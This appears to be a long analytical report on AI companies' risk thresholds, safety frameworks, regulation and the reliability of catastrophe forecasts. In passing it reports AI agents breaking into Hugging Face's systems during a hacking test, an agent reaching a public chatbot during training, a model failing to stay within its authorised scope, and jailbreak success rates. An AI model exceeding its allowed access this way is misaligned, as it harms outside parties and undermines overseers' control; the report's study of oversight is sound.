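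Anthropic replaced the pledge with two conditional commitments to delay, both of which remain in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

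Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and only one of the rivals has strong safeguards. Anthropic has no lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither commitment applies. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race with at least one reckless developer, which is a likely and dangerous situation. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

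Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be financially independent of the company. Anthropic thinks outsiders should eventually judge such arguments for all frontier developers.

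Anthropic also publishes a log of changes to its policy, so anyone can check whether the limits were loosened or tightened. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. The company had decided that the original level of ability didn't require them. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, saying that nobody could yet tell how big a buffer should be. In May 2025, the month it activated level 3, it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. A change in April 2026 tightened the policy by letting the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

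The threshold for automated AI research has changed repeatedly. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress in AI doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to increase further. If the computing power and efficiency behind models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean improving about 81-fold in a year. Since July 2026, the threshold has excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress but something else slows it enough to keep the overall rate flat.

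This wording may soon matter. METR, the safety research group, recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which covers progress in AI capabilities as a whole and compares it with progress made without much help from AI. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the answer could depend on the baseline, which Anthropic chooses.

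People disagree about whether the original pledge was ever binding. In an online discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and said it would change, but a company can reserve the right to amend a promise and still lead people to rely on it.

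### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI set its cybersecurity limit, the Critical level, well before it had a model that could reach it. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

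On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It did this before it was sure the model had reached the Critical threshold, which is how a precautionary limit ought to work.

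By then OpenAI was already dealing with an accident from July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or reaching the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

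OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

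The threshold changed what OpenAI did but didn't stop development entirely. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the company was still working out the safeguards for a Critical model after it suspected it had one. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the published tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient, although it planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model too.

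In published tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for the previous model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the model's own refusals within eight tries. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and account monitoring, so the real chance should be lower. But the framework has no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards reduce it enough.

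*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had anticipated this. It said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. OpenAI doesn't appear to have relied on this clause to release Astra.

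In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists it as a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The public documents show no numbered threshold that required this. OpenAI had released the previous model less than a month after warning that it might be Critical, but withheld Astra based on a judgement about its behaviour. The company's judgement may be stricter than its written limits, but outsiders can't predict when it will be or hold OpenAI to it.

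### Twelve frameworks compared

The two companies' policies are among the more detailed. In December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on each criterion.

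| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by adopting practices its competitors already use. Governance has the most room for improvement, which suggests that a lack of scientific knowledge is not the only obstacle. Companies in other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, but seven of the twelve AI developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

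All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The developer that scored zero for how it decided what to tolerate, and showed no sign of having consulted the public or regulators, was therefore an extreme case of a general weakness. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" where a company might have to stop, and didn't make clear who had the final say.

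The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful developer that promises little would score badly, and one that breaks detailed promises might score well. The researchers took their criteria from a scheme that SaferAI colleagues had helped to write, which was based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, and readers who think those industries are a poor model for AI will give the percentages less weight. The vagueness about tolerable risk is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check the frameworks for a number.

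According to a picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds and then shifted them under competitive pressure. The newspaper gave no source. SaferAI researchers also studied twelve companies, but their summary says only that some commitments appear to have weakened without clear justification. It doesn't give the figure of nine or establish that competition was the reason. The claim isn't usable as evidence unless someone produces the underlying count.

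### What governments require

Since 2025, governments have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Under the European Union's code of practice, a company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explain at what point the risk becomes unacceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply with the AI Act in another way.

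California requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature originally went further, with a 2025 bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its replacement follows California's approach, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

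President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios.

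| Measure | What developers must do | Who chooses the tolerable level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Define risk tiers and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| White House accord | Nothing legally binding | The developer |
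| US–China dialogue | Nothing | Nobody |

None of these measures sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The state laws define how severe a catastrophe has to be (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) but let developers decide how likely one may become. The EU code comes closest to setting a limit because it requires a company to stop at the point it has chosen, and regulators can challenge the reasoning behind that choice.

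The maximum penalties differ widely. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 81,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

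Punishing companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. Developers have begun to separate the documents that satisfy the law from the ones that set out their own ambitions. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic also deals with legal definitions in separate documents, and uses "catastrophic risk" in its own policy in the ordinary sense of the words. This separation may leave the more ambitious promises not covered by the law.

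The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will work when a model reaches a limit. California's took effect in January 2026, and the EU gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models that August. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

### The proposals of November 2026

By the end of November both leading companies were asking for common limits. Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in full:

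- developers would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release;
- government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of an employee;
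- developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- the authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

The second and fifth principles would move the decision from the developer to a public authority, which no American law does now. They don't specify what level of risk is unacceptable. Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for research on making later ones more capable. That is less than a quarter of the minimum wait it wants Congress to impose on everyone.

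Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October. The post accepts that the date probably did move, since lying to investors carries legal risk, but notes that the company kept launching products throughout. The delay may still have weakened Anthropic's competitive position, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead.

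On the same day, OpenAI proposed that the industry base its capability thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI did not propose a number, but it would make the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

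A developer can track perplexity during training, but it is a doubtful basis for a shared limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures, and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

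### Pressure from outside, and from accidents

Much of what changed AI companies' behaviour in 2026 came from outside any formal process. OpenAI paused work within days of the Hugging Face break-in, faster than any legislature could have acted. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Press reports linked that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. Like the Three Mile Island accident, these incidents changed behaviour without any known deaths.

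Public appeals have had less visible effects. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. No such agreement appears to exist as the deadline approaches. Employees joined the campaign in 2026 with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the industry's disregard for the risks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei. It is unclear how much the resignation mattered, because Amodei gives other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), including that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

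AI thresholds developed through a loosely collective process. Companies copied each other's ideas, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its release of the first one. Legislators then made frameworks compulsory, accidents exposed gaps in them, and companies responded with new safeguards. The process was fairly good at spreading the practice of writing thresholds and at forcing companies to publish them.

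The process for choosing the level of acceptable risk has been poor. Nobody asked the people exposed to the risk how much they would accept, and no authority with a duty to represent them chose a figure. The stakeholder panels that most surveyed experts favoured played no part. Developers' legal duty is now mostly to explain their own choices, which allows the public to criticise a limit but not to change it.

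### Learning or competition

A charitable reading of the changes to these policies is that the companies were learning. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were little more than chatbots, and it would have been strange if every threshold had been right. It gave reasons for its changes, and some of the changes, such as the trust's new powers, made the policy stricter. OpenAI raised its security standards after an accident showed that the old ones were too weak. Nuclear regulators and climate negotiators revised their limits too.

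On the harsher reading, companies weakened their limits whenever keeping them threatened to hurt business. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge had never stopped a training run, and Anthropic's models were becoming much more capable at the time. OpenAI had given itself permission to relax its standards if a rival did so first, and limits that depend on competitors' restraint offer the public very little protection.

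The two readings overlap, because a company can also learn something about competition. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer wouldn't reduce the total risk. If that is right, giving up the pledge was a reasonable response to the facts, and the fault lies with the lack of common rules. But the argument also suits Anthropic's interests. The pauses in August and September count against the harsher reading, because OpenAI accepted real delays while its rivals carried on. They are weaker evidence about written thresholds, because accidents seem to have prompted most of the pauses.

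Counting how many changes loosened a policy wouldn't settle the question. If new evidence were equally likely to favor tightening or loosening a limit, the chance that ten changes in a row would all loosen it would be about 1 in 1,000. But a company that deliberately started with strict limits would loosen them more often than it tightened them as it learned, even if it had no competitors.

The timing of changes would give more evidence of whether companies revise their policies because of what they learn or because of competition. If they are learning, revisions should follow new test results or research, whatever their competitors are doing. If competition is responsible, companies should loosen their policies mostly in the months before a valuable model reaches a limit or just after a rival's release. Researchers could ask people who don't know the dates to judge whether each revision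 tightened or loosened a policy, then compare those judgments with release dates and internal test records. They would need access to the internal records, which evaluators embedded in the companies might provide.

A law that also bound Anthropic's rivals would be an even better test of whether competition was all that stopped the company from keeping its pledge to pause. If it was, Anthropic should accept a legal requirement as strict as the pledge. If it argued for a weaker limit instead, its appeal to competition would look like an excuse. The same test applies to OpenAI, which has proposed shared standards.

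A smaller test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to start a training run it delayed. The company has said it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. If the run starts on time, outsiders will learn little unless Anthropic publishes the standard it applied and lets someone independent confirm that the work met it.

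## What forecasts must supply, and how reliable they are

To apply a risk threshold, someone has to estimate how likely the harm is. If a regulator lets each model add a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a mass-casualty attack, nobody can tell whether a model complies without a forecast. A useful forecast needs:

- an event that people can later agree did or did not happen;
- a date by which it has to happen;
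- a probability under each policy the decision-maker is considering;
- a range that honestly reflects how unsure the forecaster is;
- a record of how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

People in the AI debate often give a single number, their "p(doom)", for the probability that AI will cause a disaster on the scale of extinction. On its own, that number provides none of the things a forecast must supply. A PhD researcher, commenting on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends first working out the probability at which a policymaker would choose differently, then asking whether the risk is above or below it.

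### Questions that events can settle

"Will AI cause a catastrophe?" has no date, and people could argue indefinitely about whether the catastrophe had happened. Three questions could replace it:

1. Will the FBI report more than $50 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2028?
2. Before the end of 2030, will a single incident kill at least 50 people who, in the judgement of a named panel, would have lived if no AI system had been involved?
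3. Before the end of 2050, will AI directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, (a) if the United States requires government approval of frontier models by 2028, and (b) if it doesn't?

Fraud losses are easy to look up, but they aren't a catastrophe and could rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The question about 50 deaths is closer to what people fear, but the panel has to decide what would have happened without the AI system. The question about 10% of the population covers the worst disasters, but forecasters may have to wait until 2050 for an answer, and only one of its two halves can be scored. A bloodless world dictatorship or a gradual loss of control wouldn't count under any of the three.

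The detailed terms of a forecasting question can also exclude events that seem to fit it. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

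A definition can also be easy to check but measure the wrong thing. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* counts a disaster as a "moderate catastrophe" if it prompts a public statement of concern from a head of state, minister or similar official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Whether an official has made such a statement is easy to check, but it depends on how officials react as well as on how much harm the disaster does.

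### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they made and debated forecasts in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

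Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results for human extinction from AI by 2100 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024):

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert at the top of this range gives an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the bottom. The forecasters argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

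The two groups' medians differ eightfold, but under the break-even rule the groups would disagree only about precautions whose break-even point lies between 0.38% and 3%.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

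| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, although from a very low base.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters are fairly close here, although their medians for extinction differed eightfold in 2022. The expert figure was between 1% and 5% when the threshold was about 800 million deaths, so a quoted "risk of AI catastrophe" is ambiguous without a definition.

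### The MIT-led Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest survey of individual risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

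The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, out of a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These were some of the highest:

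| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The comparison gives a probability under each of two policies, which a threshold-setter would want, but the policies are vague. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic efforts short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different measures.

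The results depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the top level on any of them. The top levels include more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses (less than 0.1% of the world's annual output) and a "total surveillance state". Suppose an expert sees a 1% chance that some risk kills more than a million people, an 8% chance that it costs $100 billion without killing that many, and a further 4% chance that it leads only to total surveillance. Her probability of catastrophe is 13%, but it would be 1% if the scale counted only deaths.

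The researchers first set the dollar figure for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They didn't change the figure for "severe", the level below, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two. They also acknowledge that the harms at the top level may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million.

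Press coverage left out much of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that, by 2030, AI would either acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The experts' figure, however, includes catastrophes that kill nobody.

Adding the risks together would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. A single AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of turning catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the risks were aspects of the same few disasters, the combined chance could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

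The 2026 panel's forecasts offer a rough check. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion at 62% by 2050. If such an event does happen by then, the median expert gives a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability for dangerous capabilities alone, with the same dollar threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths.

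Part of the gap may come from the intangible harms on the Delphi scale, or from losses that build up over several years instead of in one event. Part may also come from who answered the survey, since some experts nominated themselves, only 20% of the 826 invited directly and through referrals completed it, and people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

The reported range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. If such experts tend to overestimate the risk, the true figure could be far below 16.9%, so the range doesn't capture all the uncertainty that a threshold must account for.

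Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the limit the Bureau of Reclamation used in 2003 for a dam's annual chance of failing. The comparison is a good reason to examine the risks more closely. But engineers can base their estimate of a dam's chance of failing partly on records of past failures, while the Delphi figures, as the researchers say, summarise expert beliefs.

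### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts of AI's capabilities can be checked, and they have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects. The forecasters badly underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest.

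Accounts of the contests differ on who did worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that superforecasters were the furthest off and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year.

The 2022 tournament points the same way as the second account. By 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that each group had given to the progress that actually occurred:

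| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Tournaments often grade such forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

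Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than continuing the trend.

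The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress. A developer relying on such forecasts would expect its models to reach a capability threshold later than they do. Forecasts of catastrophe aren't necessarily too low as well, because a catastrophe depends on safeguards, attackers and governments as well as on capability.

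### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give forecasts of extinction from AI no weight in policy. A government that restricts what people may do must justify the restrictions to them, and it can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. They see only three ways to justify a probability, and think each fails for AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. There is no similar set of cases for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, so they rely on personal judgement, and the reasons they wrote down in the 2022 tournament were mostly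 speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion with the Brier score.

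Those numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred in their example concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test using only rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster says 1% for events whose true probability is one in a million, 300 independent questions would probably reveal her error, because if she were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. But nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI, so a weaker form of the objection remains, which is that people can test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general but not whether she exaggerates this one.

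Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect forecasts of AI risk to be too high. Some scoring rules infinitely penalize anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. And people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because worried people choose to read about safety, or because reading about it gives people good reasons to worry.

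The essay in Breakthrough Journal focuses more on the reasoning behind the numbers. It criticises the RAND study for ruling out nuclear war as a route to extinction, when the same study considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing extremely potent greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed couldn't also build more warheads. A reader can find this inconsistency when the pathway is written out, but not from a probability of extinction based on the study.

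Surveys can also mislead through their wording. In an earlier round, the 2026 panel's members estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% while believing there was no chance that most panellists would choose that scenario. The institute corrected its report in November 2025 after critics objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

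### The replies

One reply is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast, and it has no more of a track record than the ones they criticise. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* argued in the comments that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high.

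Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Two officials could both call a risk "very unlikely" when one means 1 in 50 and the other means 1 in a million, and they might not notice until they have to agree on a budget. If both write down a figure each year, other people can see what evidence changes their minds. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a conference session on how forecasts can help officials who have to act under uncertainty. The speakers included Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters.

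The tournament results have also undermined some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They wrote in 2024 that anyone who gives the estimates any weight should prefer those of the forecasting specialists to those of the AI experts. On the questions settled since then, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the specialists were less accurate on the questions about AI.

None of this makes the probabilities reliable enough to serve as a limit. A regulator who refused a licence because a panel's median was 1.1% and the limit was 1% would be relying on a difference far smaller than the disagreement within the panel. The replies do justify using wide ranges of probabilities to check which decisions hold up throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this, but they disagree with Price about the burden of proof, which they place on those who want restrictions.

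### Why a century without disaster proves little

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Over a century, the first figure implies a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe and the second about 10%, so their advice would be very different. Now suppose a hundred years pass without one. The chance of that was:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% if the risk was 1% a year

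0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90% if the risk was 0.1% a year

The quiet century therefore favours the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in both forecasters would end up 71% confident in the more optimistic one. It would take about 330 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and five quiet years would favour it by only 1.05 to 1. Both forecasters must also assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while AI is changing so quickly.

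A single catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1. But if it were extinction, nobody would be left to revise the limit.

### What forecasters can be scored on

Shorter-term questions give much more information. Suppose the two forecasters also answer ten independent questions about the coming year, with the pessimist giving each event a 60% chance and the optimist 30%. If six of the events happen, the results favour the pessimist by almost 7 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than a century without a catastrophe.

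*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with organisers tracking which kinds of forecaster do best. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept milestone forecasts if the milestones are meaningful. They give the example of a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%, but under the question's detailed rules, AI only has to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science for the answer to be yes.

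Cybercrime losses are a better milestone because they measure harm directly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The panel's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept growing as they have since 2022, they would exceed $80 billion that year. Extrapolating trends did better than individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so the experts may be underestimating losses even in the rapid scenario. Each annual FBI report will show whether they are.

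The evidence so far gives little support to the hope that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the questions settled so far and their views on long-term risks, including extinction. More questions settle in 2030, and a link may appear then.

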